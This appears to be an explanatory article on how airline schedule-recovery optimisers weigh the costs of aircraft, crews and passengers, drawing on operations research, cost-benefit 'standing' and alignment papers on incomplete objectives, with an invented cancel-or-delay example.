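# Whose costs count when an AI optimiser reschedules disrupted flights

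## How an airline rebuilds a broken schedule

Airline disruption management, or schedule recovery, means repairing a flight timetable when an airline can no longer fly it as planned. Airlines set their timetables months ahead with little slack, so small failures are common and spread easily. In 2019, about 21 per cent of flights in the United States arrived more than 15 minutes late, according to federal figures cited in *Airline Disruption Management*, a research review (Su, Xie and colleagues, 2021).

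Experienced staff can patch the timetable by hand on most days, but a bad disruption may leave hundreds of flights and tens of thousands of passengers needing a new plan within minutes. Some airlines then use a recovery optimiser, which is software that searches for a new plan for aircraft, crews and passengers. To rank the possible plans, the software in practice needs a formula that sets, openly or not, how much an hour of a passenger's time, a longer shift for a crew and the airline's money count relative to one another.

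### The control centre and its options

An airline rebuilds its schedule in an operations control centre, where controllers for aircraft, crews, dispatch and passengers monitor the day's flights. Some disruptions start inside the airline, when an aircraft needs an unplanned repair or a pilot falls ill. The rest come from outside, mostly from weather and limits that air traffic control places on airports.

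Controllers can delay a flight or cancel it, though Su and colleagues describe cancellation as usually the last resort because of its cost. They can swap two aircraft or two crews, or call on reserves. They can also fly a crew as passengers to the airport that needs it, known as deadheading, but this is rare because it is expensive. Pilots can make up some time by flying faster, which burns more fuel. Staff must then find new seats for disrupted passengers, whose planned itinerary has become impossible because of a cancellation, a diversion or a missed connection.

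One late flight can delay several others because its aircraft, crew and passengers often go on to different flights. Su and colleagues give an example in which a thunderstorm closes an airport from 07:00 to 08:30 and one flight has to wait for it to reopen. Its aircraft is due to operate one onward flight and its crew another. The aircraft needs at least 30 minutes on the ground and the crew needs 45, so neither is ready in time and both onward flights leave at least 15 minutes late. If another aircraft is already at the airport, controllers can assign it to the flight that needs an aircraft, which then leaves on time. The other flight still has to wait for its crew.

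A delay also uses up the crew's working day. Each crew has a duty limit, the legal or contractual maximum time on duty before rest, and a delay that fits the aircraft's schedule may push the pilots past it. The airline must then find another crew or cancel the flight. Crew problems of various kinds were central to the mass cancellations at Southwest Airlines in 2022 and IndiGo in 2025.

### Putting the choice into a formula

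An optimiser needs the controllers' options as numbers. A decision variable is a number that stands for one choice. For each flight *f*, let *y* equal 1 if the airline cancels it and 0 if it flies, and let *d* be its delay in minutes. For each passenger connection *p*, let *z* equal 1 if the new plan breaks it. The objective function is the formula whose value the optimiser makes as small (or as large) as it can. A stripped-down version is:

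$$Z = \sum_{f} \left( a_f\, y_f + b_f\, d_f \right) + \sum_{p} m_p\, z_p$$

The letters *a*, *b* and *m* are weights. A weight is the amount that one unit of a harm or cost adds to the objective function. Here the units are one cancellation, one minute of delay and one missed connection. Suppose *a* is 10,000 euros and *b* is 50 euros for some flight. Cancelling it then adds as much as delaying it by 200 minutes. If nothing else differs, the optimiser will choose a three-hour delay over a cancellation, and a cancellation over a four-hour delay. The person who set the two weights determined those choices, perhaps without thinking of them as decisions about passengers.

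A constraint is a condition every acceptable plan must meet, regardless of cost. *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (De Bruin, van den Akker and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical set. An aircraft cannot fly two flights at once, and pilots must hold a licence for the type they fly. Crews must stay within their duty and rest limits. Maintenance must happen at its fixed time and place, and every aircraft and crew must finish where the normal schedule places them.

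The team, from Utrecht University and the Dutch airline KLM, minimises a cost similar in form to the formula above. It adds the expense of using a particular aircraft for each flight and of rebooking passengers who no longer fit when a smaller aircraft takes over. The team measures everything in money, which it likens to current practice at some airlines. A longer delay can lower the total cost, because a flight that waits may pick up passengers who would otherwise miss it.

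The distinction between a constraint and a weight is not as strict as these definitions imply. The KLM method accepts schedules that break duty limits during its search, but the penalty for breaking them rises as the search goes on, so that the final plan should respect the limits. Rodrigues, Turoboś and colleagues (2025), in *Disruption Management in Airline Operations*, go further with maintenance. AIRS, the recovery system they built at the software company Quantumz.io, can skip required maintenance at a very high penalty. The aircraft then makes no more flights in that plan. AIRS allows this because a strict ban could leave a badly disrupted airline with no plan at all.

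### Aircraft first, crews second, passengers last

Airlines rarely reschedule aircraft, crews and passengers all at once. They usually assign aircraft first, since aircraft are scarce and everything else depends on them. They then look for crews to operate the remaining flights, and finally for seats for the passengers. This order also ranks interests, because earlier choices limit the options for each later group. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse-Dense Flight Copy-Based Interactive Mechanism for Airline Integrated Recovery* that airlines still often take these steps one after another.

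However, the best plan for the aircraft may be a poor one for everybody else. De Bruin and colleagues tested this on KLM's European network of roughly 500 flights a day. They simulated heavily disrupted days on which a quarter of the flights then under way arrived late, by 30 minutes on average, and tracked the combined cost of delays, cancellations and missed connections. When they looked at aircraft alone, an exact method cut this cost by 40 per cent compared with letting the delays run on. They then added the crews, using a simple routine that delayed or cancelled flights until every crew's schedule was legal, and the cost of the finished plan was 47 per cent higher than that of letting the delays run on. A search that handled aircraft and pilots together reduced the cost by 42 per cent against the same baseline.

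The comparison is somewhat unfair to the step-by-step approach, because an airline with decent crew software would not repair its crew schedule so crudely. The same crude repair did much less damage after a different method of rescheduling aircraft, where costs still ended 18 per cent below the baseline. The size of the loss therefore depends on the tools, but there seems to be good evidence that it can cancel the whole gain from the first step.

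Airlines keep to the sequence largely because the full problem is so big. Modellers often represent a delay by making copies of a flight, each with a later departure time. With ten copies of each of 372 flights, there are 10³⁷² possible timetables, before anyone has assigned an aircraft or a pilot. Solvers can discard most of these without examining them, but that isn't always enough. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the conventional integrated approach found no solution for 372 flights. Their own method found one by alternating between a coarse grid of departure times and a fine one.

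Accounting for passengers makes the problem even harder. Su and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of two models on a case with more than 80,000 passengers to reallocate. One model charged a penalty for each disrupted passenger. The other worked out the rebookings, so it estimated passengers' actual delays more accurately, but it took about 25 times as long to solve. Controllers cannot wait that long. De Bruin and colleagues put the limit at a few minutes, because ground staff, airports and air traffic control must all be told about the changes and adjust to them.

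Even models with "integrated" in their name tend to leave out some of the people affected. Lin and colleagues' model covers flights, aircraft and passengers but not crews. AIRS plans aircraft and crews together and handles passengers afterwards. The KLM model includes pilots but not cabin crew, and represents passengers as costs attached to flights and connections.

### What "AI" means here

The label "AI optimiser" covers several techniques, some of them decades old. The oldest is integer programming, which represents decisions as whole numbers and uses a solver to rule out large groups of plans at once. Its great advantage is showing how far, at most, the answer can be from the best possible one. In the KLM tests that gap was never more than 0.4 per cent, but each run took around 20 minutes to reschedule the aircraft alone.

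Heuristic search is faster but does not guarantee the lowest-cost schedule. The program starts from the broken schedule, makes a small change such as a swap, and works out the new cost. De Bruin and colleagues use a version called simulated annealing, which keeps every change that lowers the cost. It keeps a change that raises the cost with probability exp((*c* − *c′*)/*T*), where *c* is the old cost, *c′* the new one and *T* a "temperature" that falls during the run. The search can therefore move away from a mediocre plan early on, but becomes less likely to accept a higher cost as *T* falls. Their program rescheduled aircraft and pilots together in under 30 seconds.

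AIRS combines the two approaches. Integer programming produces the aircraft and crew plan, and a genetic algorithm then adjusts it for the passengers. The algorithm holds 50 candidate schedules. In each round it alters 30 of them, reseats the passengers and keeps the cheapest 50. A full run on 608 flights takes nine to ten minutes.

The choice of technique can change what happens to passengers even when the weights stay the same, so knowing the weights is not enough to predict how many flights will be cancelled. In the aircraft-only delay scenarios, KLM's exact method cancelled an average of 4.3 flights and the heuristic search cancelled 0.2, though their total costs were within about a quarter of a percentage point of each other. De Bruin and colleagues explain that their search seldom tries a cancellation and treats existing ones as faults to repair. The exact method also covered only the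 next 36 hours, compared with 72 for the search, which may account for some of the difference.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, has so far mostly been used to guide such searches. De Bruin and colleagues summarise a 2023 method by Ding and others that learns which kind of change to try next. In a test on synthetic data, it solved a case with 931 flights in 15 seconds.

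Language models are the newest tool. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes assistants for flight operations that researchers are proposing, including a model trained to produce conflict-free landing sequences. In schedule recovery, a language model is more likely to pass requests between the user and other software. In *COOPA* (2026), a general planning system not specific to airlines, the language model that receives a request is instructed to do no calculation itself and to pass the full problem to a specialist agent. Scheduling problems go to an agent that works with a conventional solver. The arithmetic is then as reliable as before, but if the user has not specified the weights, a language model may supply them.

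### What airlines were using in 2025 and 2026

Most public information on how airlines rebuild schedules comes from companies with products to sell. The research papers suggest that everyday practice is well behind the state of the art. Rodrigues and colleagues write that control centres still rely heavily on manual adjustment and use few of the published models, partly because airline IT systems don't work well together and partly because controllers need to understand and override the software's suggestions. Rodrigues and colleagues are vendors, so they have a motive to make current practice look outdated. Still, the KLM team also reports that most airlines' tools treat aircraft and crews separately. KLM was still testing its own algorithm in 2025, when one of its vice presidents called it a "possible game-changer".

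GE Aerospace, the engine maker, makes the broadest claim of actual use. One of its data scientists, Evan Edwards, told an industry summit in July 2026 that three major US airlines use the company's recovery solver, according to CAPA's *Major US airlines use our network recovery solver software*. The software takes in crew, flight and hotel data. The report does not name the airlines, and it gives the aim as minimising the impact on "passengers and revenue" without indicating how the two are balanced.

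SITA, an aviation technology company, agreed in October 2026 to buy the software business Flightscape, whose products it says more than 90 airlines use every day. According to Airways Magazine's *The Software Behind Airline Recovery*, those products range from flight planning and crew management to in-flight services, so the figure is not a count of airlines that let software propose a recovery plan.

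Ryan (2026), in *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations*, reports that the flight-software company Jeppesen ForeFlight unveiled a set of AI agents in October 2026. One of them, Augmented Ops Control, evaluates possible responses to aircraft and crew disruptions. The company says its system can take account of fatigue, reserve cover, cost and crew connections. The company was still looking for airlines to join a development phase, with a wider release expected in early 2027.

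In Canada, the leisure airline Air Transat is deploying X360, a recovery platform from the Montréal start-up StratosX. The airline confirmed the project to the news site BetaKit and said the two companies are developing the product together, as McLauchlan (2026) reports in *How Air Transat hopes StratosX's AI will help it fight flight disruptions*. The project had no results to report by August 2026. StratosX's chief commercial officer, Joshua Goring, called disruption a 60-billion-dollar problem for airlines. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate with the same total, but only about 35 billion dollars of it is direct loss. The rest is passengers' lost productivity and knock-on losses in other industries, so much of the total would never appear in an airline's accounts.

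British Airways comes closest to offering a public result. PYMNTS's *AI Helped British Airways Reach Its Best On-Time Performance* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of the airline's Heathrow flights left on time in the first quarter of 2025, its best performance on record, and that its chief executive, Sean Doyle, gave much of the credit to new technology. But the airline had also taken on 600 extra staff at the airport, so the software's contribution cannot be determined from the punctuality figure. The Irish Times (2025) reports that a £100 million investment covered both the staff and the technology, while Fortune (2025) assigns the same sum to AI and automation alone.

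According to The Irish Times, one of the British Airways tools works out whether to delay a flight or to cancel it and rebook the passengers, so as to affect the fewest customers possible. Taken literally, that means someone who loses a whole day counts no more than someone who loses twenty minutes, though the real formula may well be subtler. AirlineGeeks' *How AI Helps British Airways Keep Flights On Time* (2025) adds that the airline used a tool named Runway Support to model 163 disruptions across 2024 and 2025. That figure gives some idea of scale but doesn't show how often controllers followed the tool's advice.

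Two other tools in the news do related jobs but are not recovery optimisers in the sense used here. United's Connection Saver helps passengers make their connections. Alaska Airlines' dispatchers use software from Air Space Intelligence, a start-up that the US aviation regulator has since hired to help overhaul the national airspace, as Rose (2026) reports in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*.

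Vendors that address the question say people approve the plan. Ryan reports that, according to Jeppesen ForeFlight, its agents recommend actions and explain why, and human operators remain responsible for acting on the recommendations. Approval also involves several teams. In the sequence Airways Magazine describes, controllers find a replacement aircraft, crew control checks that a qualified crew can legally work the revised flight, and dispatch assesses the flight with the new aircraft in current conditions. If the crew cannot work the flight, the aircraft plan goes back for review.

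It is harder to say how much this approval means when controllers are under pressure. Goring told BetaKit that controllers tend to take the first workable fix because they are "firefighting", and Rodrigues and colleagues say much the same. The observation is plausible, though both have products to sell. A controller with a few minutes to spare can reject a plan that looks wrong, but it is harder to reconsider what a minute of delay should cost, particularly where the software uses delay costs computed in advance, as in KLM's model.

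### An invented example: one aircraft short

In this invented case, a technical fault grounds one of a short-haul airline's aircraft, and the airline's recovery optimiser finds two workable plans. The cancel plan drops a flight with 60 passengers, who arrive 8 hours late on later services. The delay plan operates that flight and a second one with 180 passengers, both an hour late. It requires ten crew members to work 3 hours longer than planned, still within their duty limits.

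| | Cancel plan | Delay plan |
|---|---|---|
| Flights cancelled | 1 | 0 |
| Flights delayed | 0 | 2 |
| Passengers arriving late | 60 | 240 |
| Delay for each of them | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| Extra crew duty | none | 10 people, 3 hours each |
| Cost to the airline | 6,000 euros | 12,000 euros |

The 12,000 euros include the crew's overtime pay. Neither cost includes any compensation that the law might oblige the airline to pay its passengers.

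## Which parties the objective function counts

In the invented example, an airline that counts only its own money will cancel the flight, since that costs 6,000 euros and the two delays cost 12,000. An airline that counts only the hours its passengers lose will choose the delays, since passengers lose 240 hours in total under that plan and 480 under the cancellation. The two airlines may run the same software on the same problem and still choose different plans, because their formulas include different people's losses.

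### Standing

Economists say a party has standing when a calculation counts its gains and losses, whatever weight it gives them. The term comes from cost-benefit analysis, in which an analyst adds up the gains and losses from a project, such as a new road, to judge whether it is worth doing. In *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, Whittington and MacRae (1986) argued that analysts had paid too little attention to whose benefits they were adding up. The hard cases they discussed included foreigners, criminals and fetuses.

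They also listed several ways to give a party standing: it can take part in the decision, analysts can count its preferences (or its welfare, if it cannot express preferences), or someone it did not choose can represent it. Passengers on a disrupted day usually get the last of these at best. Nobody asks them which flight to cancel, and an airline employee or a software supplier chooses the value assigned to their time.

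Economists still disagree about how to settle who has standing. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, looked for answers in the method's underlying value assumptions. Zerbe (1991), in *Does benefit cost analysis stand alone?*, argued that standing is simply the issue of rights, and therefore partly a legal matter. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost‐Benefit Analysis*, found that most government agencies give their analysts only permissive or vague guidance.

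The idea applies less directly to airlines than to governments. A social cost-benefit analysis generally includes all impacts and identifies who bears them, according to the University of Queensland's *Standing and Perspective in CBA*. An airline has no such general duty and may write a formula purely for its own purposes. An airline that leaves a party out is therefore not necessarily making a mistake, but its choice still affects that party.

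### Four positions a party can have

A recovery optimiser can treat a party in four ways, and a party may be in more than one of these positions at once.

| Position | What enters the calculation | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Own term | The party's loss itself, whoever pays for it | An amount for every hour a passenger arrives late |
| Payment only | What the airline pays or expects to lose because of the party's loss | The crew's overtime pay |
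| Constraint | A limit that the party's loss may not exceed | The crew's duty limits |
| No presence | Nothing | Relatives waiting at the destination |

Strictly speaking, the objective function counts only parties that have their own term. Including the airline's payments for a party can come close, but these measure what the airline spends rather than what the party loses. If a hotel room costs the airline 80 euros, a passenger's night away from home adds 80 euros to the objective, however urgently the passenger needed to travel. If the law also requires the airline to pay compensation, the same night adds more, even though the disruption to the passenger is the same.

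A constraint prevents the optimiser from exceeding a limit but gives no protection below it. In the example, the crew's 30 extra hours fall within their duty limits, so they add only overtime pay to the cost of the delay plan.

Including a party's costs in the objective function does not guarantee that they change the decision either. Suppose the airline adds passenger delay to its own costs, at the same rate for every hour. At 20 euros an hour, it still cancels the flight, as it would if it left passengers out. At 25 euros, the two plans tie at 18,000 euros each. At 30 euros, the delay plan has the lower total, 19,200 euros against 20,400 for cancelling.

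### What published formulas include

Airlines rarely publish their formulas, but researchers do. In *Airline recovery problem under disruptions*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) sort several decades of models by what each one minimises or maximises. They trace research on aircraft recovery back to a 1984 model by Teodorović and Guberinić, which dealt with an aircraft out of service. The model could only delay flights. It minimised total delay time and did not account for the airline's finances. A 1990 model by Teodorović and Stojković could also cancel flights, and it minimised the number of cancellations as well as the delay.

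In 2000, Thengvall and colleagues approached airport closures by maximising the airline's profit. Under that objective, passengers count through the revenue they bring in and the costs they cause the airline. A passenger with a cheap ticket and no claim to compensation could count for very little, however much that person loses.

Most later models minimise "total recovery cost" instead. The table shows how many models of each kind Wu and colleagues list as using standard recovery actions, such as delays, cancellations and swaps. Some models have several objectives, and others use measures outside these three columns.

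| What the model reschedules | Models | Minimise total recovery cost | Minimise delay time | Maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft only | 19 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Crews only | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Passengers only | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Aircraft and passengers | 15 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Aircraft and crews | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 41 | 11 | 3 |

Delay time is the most common measure only among models that reschedule aircraft alone. When a model has to compare an aircraft swap with a crew's hotel bill or a missed connection, modellers nearly always use money, probably because it puts everything in one unit.

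The phrase "total recovery cost" is ambiguous about whose costs count. In the aircraft models, it typically means the cost of delays, cancellations and swaps. The "cost of delay" might cover only the airline's expenses, or it might include a value for passengers' time, so two models in the same column of the table can treat passengers quite differently. Wu and colleagues call the balance between the airline's costs and passengers' losses debatable, and criticise the models that cover both aircraft and passengers for leaving out how much passengers' preferences differ.

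A typical crew-recovery model minimises the airline's cost of covering its flights, but a few models include a separate term for crews. Chen and Chou's 2017 model minimises, among other things, the number of crews whose duties change and the largest change to any one crew's flying time. A model by Xu and colleagues for the Covid-19 pandemic includes infections among its costs.

### The 2009 competition formula

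One influential formula with a separate passenger term comes from a competition. ROADEF, the French operational research society, held it in 2009 on a problem supplied by the travel-technology company Amadeus, which *Disruption Management for Commercial Airlines* describes as a large-scale industrial one. Bisaillon, Cordeau and colleagues (2009), in *A Large Neighbourhood Search Heuristic for the Aircraft and Passenger Recovery Problem*, explain the problem and the method with which they won. The objective is a weighted sum of three costs:

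$$Z = \alpha\,O + \beta\,P + \gamma\,R$$

*O* is operating cost. It includes the hourly expense of flying any extra flight, and it falls when the airline cancels a flight. It also includes what the airline owes passengers: drinks and a meal after a long enough delay, accommodation after a delay of more than five hours, and a refund plus compensation after a cancellation.

*P*, passenger inconvenience, is the money value put on passengers' dissatisfaction, separate from any compensation they receive. It grows in proportion to how late they reach their final destination, at rates that vary with the cabin and the kind of trip. Cancelling a trip and moving a passenger to a lower cabin than they booked each add a fixed amount.

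*R* is the cost of having aircraft in the wrong places when the recovery period ends. The penalty is smallest if an aircraft of the right model is there but has a different seat layout, larger if the aircraft is a different model from the same family, and largest if no aircraft of that family is available.

The objective function counts passengers through their own term and through payments, and constraints also partly protect them. A new itinerary must take them to their original destination and may not leave before the planned departure time. They may arrive at most 18 hours late on a domestic or continental trip and 36 hours late on an intercontinental one, although these limits do not cover people who have already set off or are on the return half of their trip.

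Crews appear in neither the three costs nor the constraints, so a plan could score very well even if the airline had nobody who could legally fly it. Bisaillon and colleagues acknowledge that schedule changes affect crews, and leaving them out makes a very hard problem more manageable. The omission has probably spread beyond the competition. Wu and colleagues connect eight of the 15 aircraft-and-passenger models in the table with this problem, and note that the 2006 models by Bratu and Barnhart leave out the cost of crew recovery.

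### Counting passengers last

AIRS, a recent solver, includes aircraft, crews and passengers but can still favour some of them. It plans aircraft and crews before passengers. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, the objective of its first stage covers minutes of delay, cancellations, missed maintenance and unused airport slots, which are permissions to take off or land at a particular time. An airline that leaves a slot empty too often may lose it, so the controllers can add an artificial penalty for not using it. A constraint limits crews' flying time. Passengers' itineraries do not enter directly, so the first stage can have a term for an empty slot but has none for a missed connection.

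The second stage can still adjust flights as it reseats passengers. Among passengers who have not yet set off, it first reseats those whose cancellation would cost the most. If seats run out, those left without one will tend to be the passengers with the lowest estimated cancellation cost, whatever the journey was worth to them.

Rodrigues and colleagues concede that this division may disrupt passengers "more than necessary", and their results suggest the effect can be large. Across five test cases, the second stage cut the cost of the first passenger plan by an average of between 12 and 52 per cent, so the aircraft and crew stage had left much avoidable disruption. The tests do not show how much remained compared with a plan that included everyone from the start.

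If the airline chooses its flights before it considers passengers and cannot reopen those decisions, even a very large passenger weight may achieve nothing. Suppose the invented airline works this way and chooses its flights by operating cost. It cancels the flight, and the passenger software then has to find 60 seats on later services. Valuing an hour of delay at 1,000 euros would not reinstate the flight.

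### Does leaving a party out harm it?

There is a simple argument that an optimiser will benefit the parties it counts by harming those it leaves out. An optimiser ranks plans only by what its formula contains, so it treats two plans that differ only in an uncounted loss as equally good. The plans also draw on shared resources, such as aircraft, seats and crew hours. Sooner or later the optimiser will find a plan that improves a counted interest by using up something an uncounted party needed, and it will rank that plan higher.

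The invented example contains such a trade. When each hour of passenger delay is weighted at 30 euros, the delay plan is better by 1,200 euros. It saves 240 hours of passenger delay, partly because the crew works 30 more hours. The calculation includes the crew's overtime pay but not their tiredness. If the airline also counted tiredness at more than 40 euros per extra crew hour, the cancel plan would be better again. Counting passengers' delay but not crews' tiredness has shifted part of the burden on to the crews.

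An optimiser ranks plans by its formula almost by definition, although the search method can add bias, as KLM's heuristic did by seldom trying cancellations. The claim about shared resources is more open to doubt, because everyone's interests often coincide. An aircraft that leaves on time gets its passengers home, keeps its crew within their hours and saves the airline money. Leaving a party out of the formula does no harm while the optimiser is finding improvements of that kind, but interests conflict once there are none left to find.

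In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalise the intuition as a theorem. They model a person who cares about *L* features of the world and a machine whose objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. The person's utility *U* rises with every feature. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature uses more of them. Each feature *k* has a minimum value *b*ₖ.

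Their first result is that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from its objective must be at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were above that value, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a counted feature. That would improve its objective, so the state could not have been final.

Ending at the floor is not always bad, since the floor might be comfortable. The second result gives two conditions under which the person's utility is sure to end up below any chosen level. The first is that, for every level *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. Steadily diminishing returns to every feature satisfy this condition, given some technical assumptions. The second condition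 is that at least one omitted feature has a sufficiently low floor. If both hold, any incomplete objective eventually does harm, whichever features it mentions.

The theorem predicts harm only eventually. In the paper's worked example, a system that recommends online content, overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. A recovery optimiser chooses from a finite set of plans and runs for a few minutes, so it may stop before utility falls. The theorem therefore does not show that any airline's software leaves people worse off than the manual methods it replaces. But it gives a reason to worry more as the software improves, because a stronger search will find more of the available trades that lower counted costs by raising uncounted ones.

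Constraints in this model can be read as minimum protections. An optimiser that has duty limits but no term for fatigue should tend to use crews up to those limits whenever that improves another part of the objective, so the limits determine how much harm is possible. Passengers with neither a term nor a maximum delay are more exposed, since a plan could leave them stranded for days with little effect on the objective. The competition's 18-hour limit is crude, but it prevents this for the passengers it covers.

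Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify two cases in which an incomplete objective is safe. In the first, the machine leaves every unmentioned feature exactly as it was. An airline could try something similar by requiring that a new plan leave crews no worse off than the old one, but a serious disruption has usually ruined the old plan already. In the second, people regularly revise the objective so that it includes what matters most at the time. This works only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. It also assumes that people can see the features they left out, and an airline that reviews its weights every few months may have no record of how tired its crews were.

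### Formulas as unfinished contracts

Even if omissions are risky, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, doubt that anyone can write a complete objective. They compare an objective to a contract, which ideally would state what should happen in every circumstance but never does. Drafters cannot think of everything, each extra clause takes effort, and some things that matter are too hard to observe or verify. Drafters may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. All four reasons apply to designers of objectives, and at least the first three apply readily to airlines. For example, airlines already record minutes of delay, but usually not a pilot's exhaustion or a passenger's missed funeral.

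Economists have found that strong rewards for a measurable task can draw effort away from one that is hard to measure. The standard example is a teacher who is paid according to test scores and so spends more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that it may sometimes be better to weaken or omit a reward for something measurable. For an airline without a good measure of fatigue, that would mean being cautious about heavily penalising late departures.

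People cope with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker hired to carry boxes across a room. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker will walk around one that is in the way. A robot whose reward depends only on boxes will knock it over. An experienced controller may avoid giving the same crew a third bad day in a row, even if no written rule forbids it. An optimiser will not make such allowances unless someone programs it to. Having controllers approve its plans can restore some of this judgement, if they have time to use it.

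The two papers give only limited support to a complaint by passengers or crews. Both start from a gap between the objective and what the relevant people want, so their implications depend on who those people are. If *U* in the theorem is the airline's long-term interest, the result means that a careless formula will hurt the airline. If *U* is the welfare of everyone affected, the result supports a complaint by the people left out. An airline that cares only about profit, and has written its profit down accurately, has made no technical error. Passengers could still object that their interests should count, but they would need a moral or legal argument, which the theorem does not provide.

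### Would competition do the job anyway?

An airline might reply that it doesn't need a separate passenger term because passengers who suffer badly will fly with someone else next time, so their losses show up in the airline's accounts as lost revenue. *Air Traffic Control Delays in the US* (2026), by IATA, the airlines' global trade association, says that avoiding delay is "unambiguously" in airlines' self-interest. It notes that every minute of delay adds to their costs, and that frequent delays can damage a brand and drive passengers to competitors.

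This argument is serious because refunds, hotel rooms and lost bookings are real costs, and an airline that includes them all will treat its passengers better than one that minimises fuel and crew costs alone. But it counts passengers only through the money their delays cost the airline, which depends partly on how much their future custom is worth. Suppose an hour's delay makes any customer 2 per cent less likely to return. For a frequent flyer who would bring in 1,000 euros of future profit, the delay costs the airline 20 euros. For someone who flies every few years and would bring in 50 euros, it costs 1 euro. Both amounts are below the 25 euros at which the hypothetical airline would change its plan.

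In economic theory, markets also align interests only under stricter conditions than the objection assumes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the classic result holds only if people can trade everything that matters to them, including effects on third parties, and competition is perfect. Perfect competition means that nobody has market power, trading has no transaction costs, and everyone has the same information. Even then, the market outcome gives little weight to people who start with few resources.

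Air travel obviously falls short of these conditions. On a route with a single airline, an angry passenger may have nowhere else to go. Travellers can easily compare fares but can hardly compare how airlines choose which flights to cancel, and someone whose employer books the ticket may have no say in which airline they fly. This reply is theoretical and does not show how far air travel falls short, but it does suggest a test. If competition protects passengers, airlines should cancel or delay flights more readily on routes where they have no rival, other things being equal.

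### How much an airline-only account leaves out

The best-known attempt to measure both sides is for the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned it from NEXTOR, a group of five universities, and the Brattle Group, a consultancy. Ball, Barnhart and colleagues (2010), in *Total Delay Impact Study*, put the total cost of flight delays in 2007 at 32.9 billion dollars:

| Cost in 2007 | Billion dollars |
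|---|---|
| Airlines: crew, fuel, maintenance and other expenses | 8.3 |
| Passengers: lost time | 16.7 |
| People who avoided flying because of delays | 3.9 |
| Effect on the wider economy | 4.0 |
| Total | 32.9 |

On these figures, passengers lost twice as much as airlines did, and a formula limited to airlines' expenses would cover about a quarter of the total. The figures come from the original October 2010 release; NEXTOR issued a revised one that December. They describe delay in general, not the results of recovery decisions. For example, the passenger figure includes time lost because airlines pad their timetables, and recovery software cannot reduce that loss.

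The split between airlines and passengers is much less certain than it looks in the table. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee studied the same year and found nearly the reverse, estimating costs of 19 billion dollars for airlines and up to 12 billion for passengers. It acknowledged that passengers' costs could be higher because of missed connections and cancelled flights. Ball and colleagues included both because ordinary flight-delay statistics don't show them.

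Newer figures do not resolve the disagreement. *U.S. Passenger Carrier Delay Costs* (2025), from the US airlines' trade association, Airlines for America, cites an FAA and NEXTOR estimate of 33 billion dollars for 2019 but does not divide it between airlines and passengers. IATA puts the cost of delays caused by air traffic control between 2015 and 2025 at 10.9 billion dollars, and assigns 84 per cent of it to airlines and 16 per cent to passengers. But that estimate excludes delays due to weather or runway problems, delays shorter than 15 minutes, and knock-on delays to passengers. A passenger who lands 40 minutes late, misses the last connection and arrives the next morning would therefore count as 40 minutes late.

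## Counting flights or counting passengers

An airline has to decide what to measure before it can decide how heavily to weigh delay. It can count late flights, cancelled flights, broken itineraries or lost hours, and an optimiser that reduces one of these may increase another.

### Four measures of one plan

As in the earlier cost formula, *y* is 1 for a cancelled flight and *d* is a flight's delay. For each itinerary *p*, let *n* be the number of passengers booked on it, and let *z* equal 1 if the new plan makes it impossible. Finally, let *S* and *A* be the planned and actual times at which passenger *k* reaches the final destination. The four measures are then:

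$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Flight delay} &= \sum_f d_f\,(1-y_f) \\
\text{Cancellations} &= \sum_f y_f \\
\text{Disrupted passengers} &= \sum_p n_p\, z_p \\
\text{Passenger delay} &= \sum_k \max(0,\; A_k - S_k)
\end{aligned}
$$

Each measure leaves something out. Flight delay falls when the airline cancels a late flight, because a flight that never leaves has no delay. A count of cancellations treats a flight with 30 passengers like one with 180. The number of disrupted passengers does not distinguish someone who gets a seat an hour later from someone who spends the night at the airport, and it omits people who arrive three hours late on the flight they booked. Passenger delay includes all these losses but adds them up, so 60 people who lose eight hours each count the same as 480 people who lose one hour each.

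In the invented example, the measures disagree about which plan is better. The table also includes a plain count of everyone who arrives late.

| | Cancel plan | Delay plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight delay | 0 minutes | 120 minutes | Cancel |
| Passengers arriving late | 60 | 240 | Cancel |
| Cancellations | 1 | 0 | Delay |
| Disrupted passengers | 60 | 0 | Delay |
| Passenger delay | 480 hours | 240 hours | Delay |

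An airline that wanted to affect as few customers as possible, as British Airways reportedly does, would cancel the flight in this case. Its passengers would lose twice as many hours as they would under the delay plan.

The same thing happens in realistic tests. Lin and colleagues report several of these measures for ten cases built from the 2009 competition data. In one case, with 272 flights and 19,704 passengers, their plan cancelled four flights, delayed none and gave every passenger a seat. Passengers still lost a total of 20,370 minutes, or about 340 hours, which a controller who looked only at flight delay would have missed.

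Lin and colleagues also varied the weights in a case with 121 flights. Raising the weight on each minute of flight delay reduced total flight delay, but the optimiser cancelled more flights. When they raised the weight on each passenger left without a seat, fewer passengers lost their trip but total passenger delay grew.

A measure of passenger delay also needs a rule for people who never arrive. This model leaves anyone without a new seat out of the delay total and adds a fixed penalty of 2,500 dollars for each of them instead. A minute of passenger delay costs 64 cents, so leaving someone without a seat adds as much to the objective as making that person about 65 hours late. If the penalty were very small, the optimiser could reduce the delay total by leaving the people who are hardest to rebook without seats.

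### The delays that flight averages miss

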